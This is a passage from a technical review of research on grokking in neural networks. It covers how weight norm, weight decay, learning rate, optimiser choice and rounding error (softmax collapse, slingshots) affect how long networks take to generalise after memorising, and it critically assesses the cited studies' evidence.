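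It is less clear whether the clamp does anything that weight decay doesn't. Truong and colleagues concede that holding the norm low looks the same as using stronger decay. They argue that holding it high is different, because no weight decay setting makes a network generalise at a norm of 63 to 71. But they only compared against weight decay (λ) of 1 and above, and they report elsewhere that unclamped runs with λ = 0.3 generalised at about 63.

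### An exponential delay and its limits

Truong and colleagues then repeated the experiment at ten held norms. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the critical norm, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the critical norm. Raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical norm therefore slightly more than doubles the time. A single coefficient of about 7.5 in the exponent fitted the results across four moduli from 41 to 71.

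This explains why high norms can seem to prevent generalisation. At the base learning rate, no network held at 1.30 times the critical norm generalised within 20,000 steps, but most had by 30,000. In an earlier paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues either froze the norm at memorisation or switched off weight decay in six networks. None of the six generalised, while all three networks without either change did. The researchers took this as evidence that the norm has to fall for a network to generalise. In the clamp paper, they suggest that freezing the norm doesn't prevent generalisation but delays it beyond the end of the experiment.

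The two possibilities may be impossible to tell apart at the norms memorising networks usually have. In the delayed runs of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the norm at memorisation was typically about 2.4 times the norm at generalisation. If the time to generalise kept growing exponentially with the norm up to that level, freezing the norm there would make generalisation take tens of thousands of times as long.

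Below 0.90 times the critical norm, the measured times begin to depart from the fitted exponential. For modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times the critical norm memorised but did not generalise within the available steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that the weights were too small to form the solution efficiently.

At 1.30 times the critical norm, networks generalised sooner than the exponential predicts, taking about 0.7 times the predicted number of steps for modulus 59 and 0.4 times for modulus 41. The researchers concluded that the growth in delay slows at high norms, but this apparent slowdown may result from rounding error. When Truong repeated the modulus 59 runs with higher numerical precision, the result at 1.15 times the critical norm hardly changed. At 1.25 times, networks generalised after about 25,000 steps at ordinary precision, but had not generalised after 60,000 at the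 higher precision. The follow-up therefore fits the exponential only up to 1.15. At higher norms the true delay may grow faster than the exponential, and the experiments do not rule out a norm above which these networks never generalise.

### Why a high norm slows generalisation

Raising the norm of an unnormalised network usually also raises its scores, so the clamp cannot separate their effects. Truong separated them by dividing the scores by a constant, called a temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so it does not affect the norm.

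For modulus 59, holding the norm 15% above its critical value lengthened the time to generalise from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Dividing the scores by 1.5 at the same norm cut the time to 4,700 steps, and dividing by 1.7 cut it to 3,450. The time to memorise barely changed. Bringing the scores back to their usual size removed 83% of the extra time for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. Under cross-entropy, then, a high norm slows generalisation mainly because it makes the network too confident in its training answers.

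Exponential shrinkage of the loss gradient as the margins widen would make the weights change direction more slowly, but it can explain at most part of the exponential. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, which largely cancels any uniform shrinkage. Truong and colleagues have not derived the exponent from theory.

With squared-error loss, the targets fix the size of the scores, so the norm cannot act in this way. Holding the norm 15% too high still made generalisation take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. Truong does not identify the cause of the remaining delay.

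### How much of the threshold view survives

The clamp results support *Omnigrok*'s claims that large weights lengthen the delay, small weights shorten it, and holding the norm low speeds up generalisation without any change to the data. But they contradict the idea that a network has to reach one particular norm to generalise. The norm doesn't have to be falling either, since the clamped networks generalised at a constant norm. In ordinary training, the critical norm seems to be roughly the norm the network has reached by the time it has learned the rule.

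Liu and colleagues computed the reduced loss behind the U-shaped test curve by training networks at fixed norms for a limited number of steps, as in a clamp experiment. On modular addition, the right-hand side of the U may therefore come partly from networks that would have generalised with more training. This may not be true of every task. If the two-weight model is at (0, 2) with its norm fixed at 2, its training loss is exactly zero, so its weights don't change and it never generalises.

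Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, reproduced the main clamp result by holding the norm of a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation at values from 35 to 70, with three runs at each. Each 10-unit increase in the norm multiplied the time to generalise by at least 31. Raising the norm 10% above 45, roughly where ordinary runs settled, multiplied the time by at least 4.7. This matches the clamp results of Truong and colleagues on a similar transformer, where the exponent was about 15, twice that of their two-layer networks. Howe's runs at about 65 and above had not generalised after 50,000 epochs, so generalisation at those norms may be either very slow or impossible.

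Howe also found that the norm matters much less when an additional loss helps the network learn its features. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), this loss pushed the network to represent pairs with the same sum in similar ways. The norm rose to between 105 and 150, but 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. Howe then gave ordinary networks the same high norms, step by step, without the additional loss, and none of 15 generalised. So a network can generalise at a high norm, but a high norm makes the solution much harder to find when the network has to discover the features itself.

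This evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. The two-layer networks have only about 100,000 weights, most of the tasks are modular addition, and the main clamp studies come from one small group. Howe's work is separate but not fully independent, because Truong gave feedback on it. Layer normalisation, which most large language models use, weakens the effect of the total norm. Truong and colleagues also learned less from the clamp on sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones. There, networks again generalised at a norm that depended on weight decay and hardly on the learning rate, but holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay.

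## How the speed of norm decay sets the delay

In ordinary training the norm is free to change, and weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. If nothing else acts on the weights, they shrink to about 37% of their original size in 1/(ηλ) steps, which we can call one decay time. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a decay time is 1,000 steps. If the delay before generalisation is mostly the time the norm takes to fall, it should last a few decay times whatever the values of η and λ.

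### The norm-separation delay law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this idea into a formula. In their law, the delay is proportional to

(1/ηλ) × ln(V_mem/V_post),

where V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation and V_post the squared norm after generalisation. If decay alone acted, the constant of proportionality would be ½, because the squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the norm. The law would then match the estimate in *Omnigrok*, with two norms measured during the run in place of the starting norm and the critical norm. The logarithm makes the delay much less sensitive to the norms than to the decay. Halving λ doubles the delay, but so does raising the ratio of squared norms from 10 to 100.

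Truong and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form under four main assumptions:

- The loss gradient is zero at every perfect fit, and near such a fit the network's output is roughly linear in its weights.
- The learning rate is at most λ/L, where L limits how sharply the loss curves.
- The optimiser reaches a memorising solution with a large norm before decay can shrink the weights.
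- A perfect fit whose norm is clearly larger than that of the generalising solution does worse on new data.

The link between norm and generalisation comes from the last assumption, so the proof cannot explain that link. The upper bound also shares a weakness with the *Omnigrok* estimate, since both treat the loss gradient as negligible compared with the decay.

### How well the law fits its own runs

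The evidence consists of 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. For the arithmetic tasks, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the table, mostly with AdamW, and set both accuracy thresholds at 99%. They varied λ on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and ten runs per setting. If decay alone acted, the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm would be 500 steps in every row of this table:

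| λ | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Generalisation time | Approximate delay | Delay × λ / logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2.28 | 2,100 | 990 | 434 |

The values in the last column decrease steadily but stay within 25% of 500, which is good agreement for a formula with no fitted constant. A value can exceed 500 if the loss gradient rebuilds some of the norm that decay removes, and can fall below it because a network can pass 99% test accuracy before its norm has finished falling.

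The generalisation time fell only sixfold as λ rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. Truong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a smaller gap between the norms at strong decay, but the logarithm that measures this gap is slightly larger at λ = 1. Memorisation time is a better explanation. It counts towards the generalisation time but is not covered by the law, and it rose from about 600 steps to about 1,100. Without it, the remaining delay fell about twelvefold.

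With λ = 0.01 or 0.001, none of the 20 networks generalised within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that these networks had no gap in norm to drive generalisation. But if the norm had as far to fall as in the other runs, the law predicts delays of around 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and 1,000,000 steps at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01 the squared norm had already dropped by 19% when training stopped, so these runs may have been too short.

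Very strong decay caused a different failure. With λ = 2, three of ten networks generalised, after about 44,000 steps on average, and with λ = 5 none did. At λ = 2 the squared norm was about 600 both at memorisation and at the end, so the law predicts no delay. Truong and colleagues also offer a proof that, under weight decay, a delay can occur only if the norm is higher at memorisation than after generalisation. Either the three successful networks also took tens of thousands of steps to memorise, or they contradict that result.

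Under AdamW, the squared norm approached its final level at about 0.14% per step, about 30% slower than weight decay alone would produce. Decay alone shrinks the weights by ηλ, or 0.1%, per step, which shrinks the *squared* norm by 0.2%. The slower fall again suggests that the loss gradient was counteracting the decay of some weights. Truong and colleagues mistakenly compare the measured rate with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW speeds up the decay by 41%.

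The law predicts the delay less accurately when the task changes. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps, a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay fell only by a factor of 1.7. For multiplication modulo 97, the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger norm at memorisation, but the larger norm raises the logarithm by only about a fifth. In the sparse parity runs, the norm rose after memorisation and there was no delay, as the law predicts.

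### A large sweep with weaker exponents

Anish Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits a formula to data instead of deriving one. The sweep covered 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW for up to 150,000 steps: two tasks, three widths, and four values each of the training fraction, the learning rate and the weight decay. Each configuration had one run. Training diverged in 28 of them, and 297 of the other 356 generalised. Among these, the generalisation time was roughly proportional to

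H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width and D is the share of the table used for training. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter. Doubling the weight decay cuts it by 36% and doubling the learning rate by 29%, whereas the delay law predicts that either would halve the delay.

Part of the difference arises because Kataria fitted the generalisation time, which includes the time to memorise, rather than the delay alone. In some runs the delay was only 100 steps. In the weight-decay table above, the exponent between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 is about −1.1 for the delay but about −0.8 for the generalisation time. Kataria also found that weight decay matters less when the network has more data, as we would expect if many of the data-rich runs had little delay to shorten.

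The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. Most of these had weak decay, so omitting them makes generalisation under weak decay look faster than it is and pulls the exponent towards zero. Kataria fitted a second model that includes these runs as unfinished, but reports only that its coefficients have the same signs.

The learning-rate exponent varies widely between studies. In Truong and colleagues' runs, cutting η by a factor of 20 made generalisation take 119 times as long, an exponent of −1.6. When steps are small, a lower learning rate should slow every process by the same factor as the cut in η, so something else must have helped at the higher rates. Noise from training on random batches of 512 examples is one candidate. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, found an exponent of about −0.9 on a similar task, where raising η from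 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the time at which AdamW first reached 95% test accuracy from 6,750 steps to 838.

Wang also recorded when accuracy passed 95% and stayed there. By that measure, the times for the two learning rates were almost equal, at 7,633 and 7,769 steps, because at the higher rate the networks kept falling back below the threshold. A law for the delay may therefore hold for the first crossing but not for lasting generalisation.

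### Is there a boundary in weight decay?

Kataria reports a sharp boundary near λ = 1. Nearly all configurations generalised at or above it, while fewer than 60% did at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorising is a stable end state below the boundary, and that more training would therefore not lead to generalisation.

Kataria's repeat runs count against this conjecture. One configuration with λ = 0.1 generalised in all five repeats, after about 13,000 steps on average. Four configurations with λ = 0.3 also generalised in every repeat.

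The limit on training steps explains some of the failures. Two of the repeated configurations used 30% of the table and took about 10 and 17 decay times to generalise. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a decay time is 10,000 steps, so generalising would take 100,000 to 170,000 steps at the same multiples, and the limit was 150,000. Kataria notes that near this setting, chance differences between runs can determine whether a network generalises in time.

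At η = 0.003, however, the same calculation gives only 33,000 to 57,000 steps, so the limit cannot easily explain failures at higher learning rates. Unstable training may explain some of them, since the runs that diverged outright also combined a high learning rate with weak decay.

The measured norms are hard to reconcile with decay acting alone. In Kataria's 14 delayed runs, the norm typically fell to 0.42 times its value at memorisation. Decay alone would do this in 0.87 decay times, but the data-poor configurations needed 10 and 17. If their norms fell by a similar factor, the loss gradient must have counteracted the decay for most of that time.

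The norm at memorisation had almost no relation to the generalisation time (rank correlation 0.06). This is weak evidence against the delay law, because the decay time varies by a factor of up to 900 across the sweep, enough to hide a logarithmic effect. With 14 runs, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Kataria writes that networks whose norms fell faster generalised sooner, but gives no correlation and lists this among the predictions still to test.

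### An exact clock for linear models

Kim derived the exact decay time for linear models trained on squared error, including the effect of momentum. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a velocity. At each step it multiplies the old velocity by β, subtracts η times the gradient, and adds the result to the weights. If the gradient stays constant, the step grows towards 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times its size without momentum, which is ten times for β = 0.9.

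Now take a combination of weights, q, that affects no training output, such as w₁ − w₂ in the two-weight model, so that only decay can change it. If decay enters as a penalty on the squared norm, it passes through the velocity, and the value of q at step k obeys

q_(k+1) = (1 + β − ηλ) q_k − β q_(k−1).

Substituting q_k = ρ^k gives ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. For small ηλ, the larger solution is close to 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), and it governs the slow decline. The number of steps q needs to shrink from q₀ to a small value ε is then about

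((1 − β)/(ηλ)) × ln(q₀/ε).

This is coupled decay. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly rather than through the velocity, so the factor 1 − β disappears and the decay time is 1/(ηλ). In Kim's example, with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, q halves every 332 steps under coupled decay and every 6,930 steps under decoupled decay. The speed of decay can therefore differ about twentyfold between two training runs with the same three settings, depending on how the software applies the decay.

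Kim's logarithm includes only the part of the weights that affects new outputs but not training outputs, while the delay law uses the whole squared norm. The two can give different delays even in the two-weight model. Starting from (3, −1), the delay law with a constant of ½ gives 0.80 decay times, the same as the *Omnigrok* formula. The model doesn't add new numbers accurately until long after that.

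After a simulated linear model had fitted its data, Kim rescaled this part of the weights and the matching part of the velocity. This left every training output unchanged, but with each doubling the model reached the chosen threshold 332 steps later, as the formula predicts.

Kim then trained a small two-layer network on addition modulo 17, using coupled decay and starting weights five times the usual size. The experiment covered 27 combinations of η, λ and β. In the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time taken to get there was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. This test of the decay is less demanding than it looks, because changing η or β speeds up or slows down almost everything in training, including feature learning. Only λ changes the decay alone, and it varied just threefold. All the runs also used the same random initialisation and data split.

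The linear theory fits the details less well. In the main run, the test loss approached its final level 25% more slowly than predicted. The part of the weights that should have decayed at the predicted rate, identified using the network's features at step 2,000, shrank several times more slowly still. Kim concludes that the features were changing during the delay, which the theory does not describe.

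### What the decay time leaves out

The amount of data had the largest exponent in Kataria's sweep, but it does not affect the speed of norm decay in Kim's account. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) found a similar result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on the squared norm of the weights. The generalisation time was proportional to 1/λ and grew only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. Fewer examples lengthened the delay by making the model fit its training data sooner, whereas in Kataria's networks they made generalisation itself much later. Slower feature learning would explain the difference, since a linear model does not learn features.

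Manir and Rupa trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, using the same η = 0.001 and λ = 1 as Truong and colleagues. But they trained on 20% of the addition table instead of 50%, and the average delay was 50,800 steps instead of about 1,000. For decay alone to take that long, the squared norm would have to shrink by a factor of about 10⁴⁴. The transformers also differed in width and other details, but no plausible difference in norm could account for the delay.

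Chance also affects the delay. Manir and Rupa trained a smaller network without attention five times with identical settings and training data, and the decay time was the same in every run. Three runs had delays between 20,000 and 32,000 steps, one had a delay of 210,000, and one had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000.

These results agree with the clamp experiments that Truong and colleagues ran later, in which networks generalised at a constant norm. Networks can also generalise late without weight decay, although all of these formulas give an infinite delay in that case.

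### Changing the optimiser

The same λ can have very different effects under different optimisers. When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the weights of all ten networks shrank almost to zero, and none memorised anything. AdamW rescales the gradient, so its steps can offset strong decay, but the plain gradient was too weak to do so here.

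Comparisons of delays across optimisers therefore need care. Manir and Rupa found nearly equal average delays of 50,800 steps for their transformer and 45,600 for a network without attention, and concluded that most of the reported gap between the two network types comes from training settings. But they trained the network without attention by gradient descent with momentum, using η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 and β = 0.9. If the decay was coupled, as it usually is in this method, one decay time was about 6,700 steps. In that case, the delay was about 7 decay times for this network and about 51 for the transformer.

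Muon, a newer optimiser, often shortens the delay. It orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix, which means giving the update equal strength in every direction. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit et al., 2025) reported that networks generalised after 103 epochs on average with Muon and 153 with AdamW.

Wang tested Muon's two components separately on addition modulo 97. With orthogonalisation alone, the model reached 95% test accuracy in 1,744 steps, compared with 1,856 for full Muon and 2,372 for AdamW. Rescaling the update, the other component, gave no speed-up by itself. Full Muon was slower than AdamW on subtraction.

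The delay law does not readily explain Muon's advantage over AdamW. Wang found that, at generalisation, the largest factor by which any weight matrix stretched its input was about a third as large with Muon as with AdamW, which suggests that Muon's solution has a smaller norm. Under the law, a smaller final norm lengthens the delay unless the norm at memorisation is also smaller.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon and AdamW both fitted the training data within 200 to 800 steps, so they differed almost entirely in the delay before generalisation. Averaged over the settings that worked, the delay was 12,544 steps with Muon and 30,100 with AdamW. Muon's advantage was smaller when each optimiser used a selected setting, with median generalisation times of 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW.

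The two studies found different results for how well networks keep their accuracy after generalising. In Wang's study, networks trained with Muon kept it better than those trained with AdamW at the main learning rate. In *Post-Grokking Collapse*, no Muon setting was fully stable. On subtraction modulo 113, test accuracy with Muon fell as low as 1.5% after the network had generalised, while the AdamW run stayed above 95%.

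### Predicting a delay in advance

Before training, we can calculate the decay time from the settings alone, but predicting the actual length of the delay requires more information. After one finished run, we can estimate how the delay would change with a different λ, provided that there is plenty of data and the decay is neither so weak that training ends before the network generalises nor so strong that the network cannot memorise.

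The delay law requires both norms, but the second can't be measured until the network has generalised. Truong and colleagues propose estimating it by fitting a curve to the squared norm over the 100 steps after memorisation and taking the level at which the curve flattens out. In 60 runs, the predicted delay was wrong by 35% on average, and it was too long in 57 of them. The runs all used the same settings, and their delays had a standard deviation of about 19% of the mean. Predicting the average delay from earlier runs would have given an error of roughly 15%. The method could still be useful for a new setting, where no such average exists.

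Kataria's formula predicts the delay from the settings alone, but fitting it requires a sweep on the same kind of network and task. Kataria left out the runs with one value of a setting, refitted a version of the formula that included interactions between settings, and predicted the missing runs. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth were off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting.

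Kim's formula uses the part of the weights that affects outputs on new inputs but not on training inputs. For a linear model, we can calculate this part from the starting weights and a sample of new inputs, without knowing the right answers. For a network, the calculation becomes inaccurate as the features change.

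## How networks generalise while the norm keeps rising

Some networks have generalised without weight decay, or in spite of it, while their parameter norm kept rising. Nanda and colleagues had earlier described weight decay as necessary for grokking because their modular addition network did not generalise without it. In most of the cases where the norm rose, the loss gradient had not vanished and could still change what the network computed. In others, a penalty on something other than the norm moved the weights towards the rule.

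### Rising norms on digits and modular arithmetic

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) made a network generalise late on MNIST while its norm grew. The experiment started from the MNIST task in *Omnigrok*, with 1,000 training images, starting weights eight times the standard size, and AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01. There, the norm fell as test accuracy rose. Golechha then subtracted 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm from the loss, so that larger weights lowered the loss. Test accuracy still rose long after training accuracy, but the norm now climbed from roughly 100 to 400.

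The added term is tiny, but it can outweigh weight decay because Adam enlarges small gradients, up to a limit set by a small constant in its denominator, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the network fits its training data and the loss gradient almost vanishes, the term makes each weight grow by about 0.004% per step, while weight decay shrinks it by 0.001%. The network still generalised, even though the net effect of the two was to make its weights grow.

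A network can therefore generalise late on this task without its norm falling. One hand-tuned setting cannot rule out that the norm affects the delay, so it does not establish Golechha's broader conclusion that weight norms do not cause grokking. Golechha also used weight decay, and the norm fell on the IMDb film reviews. Truong and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing grokking with a rising norm on both MNIST and IMDb, even without weight decay.

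The loss function may matter too. Golechha describes the loss as cross-entropy but lists it as squared error in the settings. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) used cross-entropy, 200 digits and starting weights 100 times the usual size, and found that generalisation came entirely from a falling norm.

Singh and colleagues trained student networks on modular arithmetic with a teacher and no weight decay, and the networks ended with larger norms than they started with. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that generalising solutions have small norms. But a network that starts with small weights may end above its starting norm whichever solution it finds.

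In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 40% of the sums modulo 113, without a teacher or weight decay. Under ordinary cross-entropy, test accuracy stayed at chance. When they changed the formula that turns scores into probabilities, the same network generalised, and its norm rose substantially.

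### Generalising before memorisation is complete

Whether the norm rises or falls can depend on how much of the training data the network has already fitted. Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of different widths on 3,000 sums modulo 113. The network with a width of 64 memorised all the sums first, and its norm fell as it later generalised. The network with a width of 8 could memorise only some of them. Its training accuracy stalled at a middling level, then rose together with its test accuracy and norm. Huang and colleagues call this pattern "progression".

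They explain the difference by what each network gains from learning the rule. The wide network's training loss is already near zero, so the rule's main advantage is that it needs a smaller norm. The narrow network still gets many training answers wrong, so the rule directly reduces its loss.

The balance equation for the norm supports the same conclusion. As the rule corrects the narrow network's remaining wrong answers, those examples begin to raise the norm instead of lowering it. In the wide network, this upward effect has mostly faded before the rule takes over, so weight decay outweighs it and the norm falls.

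The network's width changed along with the order of events, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. In five runs of the narrow network from different random starts, the rule developed at very different speeds, and not every run showed clear progression.

### A better direction at a larger norm

Multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its answers. Accuracy depends on the direction of the weights, which can improve while their norm grows. Suppose a linear model puts a weight a on a feature that equals the right answer, 1 or −1, and weights with a total norm of b on nuisance features. Its accuracy on new examples depends only on a/b. Increasing a from 1 to 6 and b from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 84% to 99.9%, while the norm grows from 1.4 to 6.3.

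Cross-entropy can cause such a change without weight decay, since the max-margin theorems guarantee that the direction of the weights keeps shifting towards wider training margins as the norm grows. But the shift is extremely slow. In a linear model, halving the error in the direction requires squaring the training time, so a model that has trained for 1,000 units of time would have to continue to 1,000,000. Rounding error can stop the shift long before that.

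### When rounding error stops training

Most networks train with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so adding anything much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Softmax sums the exponentials of all the scores. If the right answer's score is more than about 16 above the others, rounding removes the wrong answers from this sum. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and the loss on that example and the gradient for the right answer's score are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this *Softmax Collapse*.

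Under gradient flow, the one-weight model would need about 9 million units of time to reach a margin of 16, or about 9 billion steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam can reach that margin far sooner because it enlarges small gradients.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the collapse prevents networks from generalising without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy on modular addition rose until the collapse set in, which happened earlier with 16-bit numbers and later with 64-bit ones. With only 40% of the pairs for training, the collapse came before any progress on the test data, even at 64 bits. The researchers also set the gradients on the right answers to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way. This is stronger evidence than the timing, because it reproduces the effect without the rounding.

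They trace the collapse to the direction of the gradient once training accuracy reaches 100%. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that only scales up the scores reached 0.9, so most of each update made the network more confident without changing any answer.

Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

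s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

If the right answer scores 10 and the wrong answer scores −10, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while StableMax gives it 0.8%. The wrong answer therefore keeps contributing to the gradient under StableMax. Networks trained with StableMax generalised without weight decay on the usual arithmetic tasks and on sparse parity.

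StableMax also makes the norm grow faster. One example is a model with a single weight w that starts at 0 and gives two answers the scores w and −w. With softmax, gradient flow brings w to 4.1 at t = 1,000 and 7.6 at t = 1,000,000. With StableMax, w reaches 8.4 and 52 at the same times. Some of the rise in norm that Prieto and colleagues saw may therefore come from the new loss, regardless of which solution the network was learning.

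The second remedy, ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), leaves the loss alone and removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

θ ← θ − η[∇L − (θ·∇L/‖θ‖²)θ].

Each step is at right angles to θ, so the norm cannot fall and rises only very slightly. A network trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorising the training data. So it needed neither weight decay nor a falling norm to generalise. This agrees with Truong's finding that shrinking the scores removes most of the delay caused by a high norm.

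Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and stopping the runaway growth of the scores. This explains why learning slows down or stops, but not why the rest of the gradient leads to the rule. Avoiding the collapse is also not always enough for generalisation. Singh and colleagues also used StableMax, but their network, trained on 30% of the table without a teacher or weight decay, had still not generalised after 15,000 steps.

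Squared error avoids the collapse because a score that overshoots its target increases the loss. This fits the earlier reports of networks that grok under squared error without weight decay. But those networks had one hidden layer, and Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks did not generalise in the same settings. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) also reports no grokking in an ordinary dense network with default starting weights and no weight decay.

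### Slingshots

Power and colleagues trained a network for a million steps using cross-entropy without weight decay, a setup in which rounding error might be expected to stop training. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) reports repeated instability during training in a transformer trained on modular division with nearly the same settings.

The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the norm of the last layer alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. While the norm grew, the features produced by the earlier layers hardly changed. Each period of growth ended with a spike in training loss, after which the features changed quickly, the norm levelled off, and test accuracy often jumped. Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot. Over a whole run, the last-layer norm rises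 in steps, and the network generalises during this overall rise.

In these experiments, slingshots appeared with Adam and similar adaptive optimisers, but not with stochastic gradient descent. When training used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation, networks almost never grokked without slingshots. Raising the small constant in Adam's denominator from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ removed the slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps.

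Thilak and colleagues suspected that the weights were moving into regions where the loss curves too sharply for Adam's steps. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the spikes to rounding error instead. For each example, the gradients on the scores should add up to zero. If there are three possible answers and each wrong one has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the gradients should be 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁸ and −2 × 10⁻⁸. Softmax Collapse rounds the last one to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

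This small imbalance starts a feedback loop. The last layer has one list of weights per answer, and the average of these lists drifts opposite to the average feature. The features then drift further from the average weights, which makes the weights drift faster. Both grow exponentially, much faster than the logarithmic growth in the max-margin theorems.

Some examples move faster than others in this process, and eventually a few margins fall back below the rounding threshold. The gradient on the right answer then returns for those examples. Because Adam has adjusted to extremely small gradients, it takes a step about 50 times as large as the previous one, and the loss jumps to roughly the level of guessing.

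Two interventions support this explanation. Liu and colleagues removed the spikes by calculating the loss in 64-bit numbers while keeping the weights in 32 bits. They also removed them by subtracting the average gradient from every score's gradient, so that the gradients summed to zero again. When they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with an enormous learning rate after the loss had reached zero, a spike still occurred at about the same time as before. Large steps therefore matter more than anything specific to Adam, although only Adam recovered afterwards.

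In their run on modular division, test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that each spike moves the weights away from a poor fit and lets training settle on a better one. If so, late generalisation in such runs would be a side effect of rounding error.

The link between spikes and generalisation is less certain than the cause of the spikes. A larger constant in Adam's denominator prevents slingshots, but it also makes Adam's steps smaller when gradients are tiny, which could itself delay generalisation. Networks can also generalise without slingshots, since those trained with StableMax did so without the collapse that triggers them. Generalisation without weight decay may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which includes runs without weight decay, describes networks that generalise and later lose that ability.

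### Penalties on sparsity or rank

Penalties on quantities other than the squared norm can also pull a network slowly towards the rule. Notsawo and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 97 with three penalties. The first was the usual penalty on the squared norm. The second was on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours sparse solutions, where many weights are zero. The third was on the sum of the weight matrices' singular values, which favours matrices made of few patterns (low rank). The network generalised late with each penalty, and the delay was longer when the penalty was weaker.

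The linear model trained only on the input (2, 1) with target 2 shows why the norm can rise under a sparsity penalty. The fit with the smallest norm is (0.8, 0.4), with norm 0.89, and the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (1, 0), with norm 1. If the true rule is y = x₁, a model that moves from (0.8, 0.4) to (1, 0) learns the rule while its norm rises by 12%. The two-layer network with effective weights u₁² and u₂² reached the same (1, 0) while its norm fell, so the direction of the change here depends on how the network represents the rule.

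Notsawo and colleagues proved that the two stages of training under weight decay also occur with a broad class of other weak penalties. The second stage again takes a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. The proof requires a starting point close enough to a perfect fit. The result predicts late generalisation only if the property the penalty favours also helps on new data.

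They checked this condition on linear models whose true weights were sparse. With weight decay alone, the error on new data changed abruptly late in training, but the model did not recover the true weights, for which it needed the sparsity penalty. When they replaced the single layer with several linear layers, the model recovered the sparse weights without any penalty, because gradient descent in deeper linear networks already tends towards sparse solutions.

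### A model in which the norm can move either way

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough for us to calculate the norms of its memorising and generalising solutions. The right answer y is 1 or −1. One true feature equals εy, where ε sets its size, and the other d are nuisance features. The model's output is

uv × (true feature) + w · (nuisance features),

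and training adjusts u, v and the nuisance weights w to reduce the squared error on n examples. The learned share of the true feature is θ = εuv, a single number here rather than the whole set of weights. On a new example, the output is θy plus random noise of typical size ‖w‖. Test accuracy is therefore exactly Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

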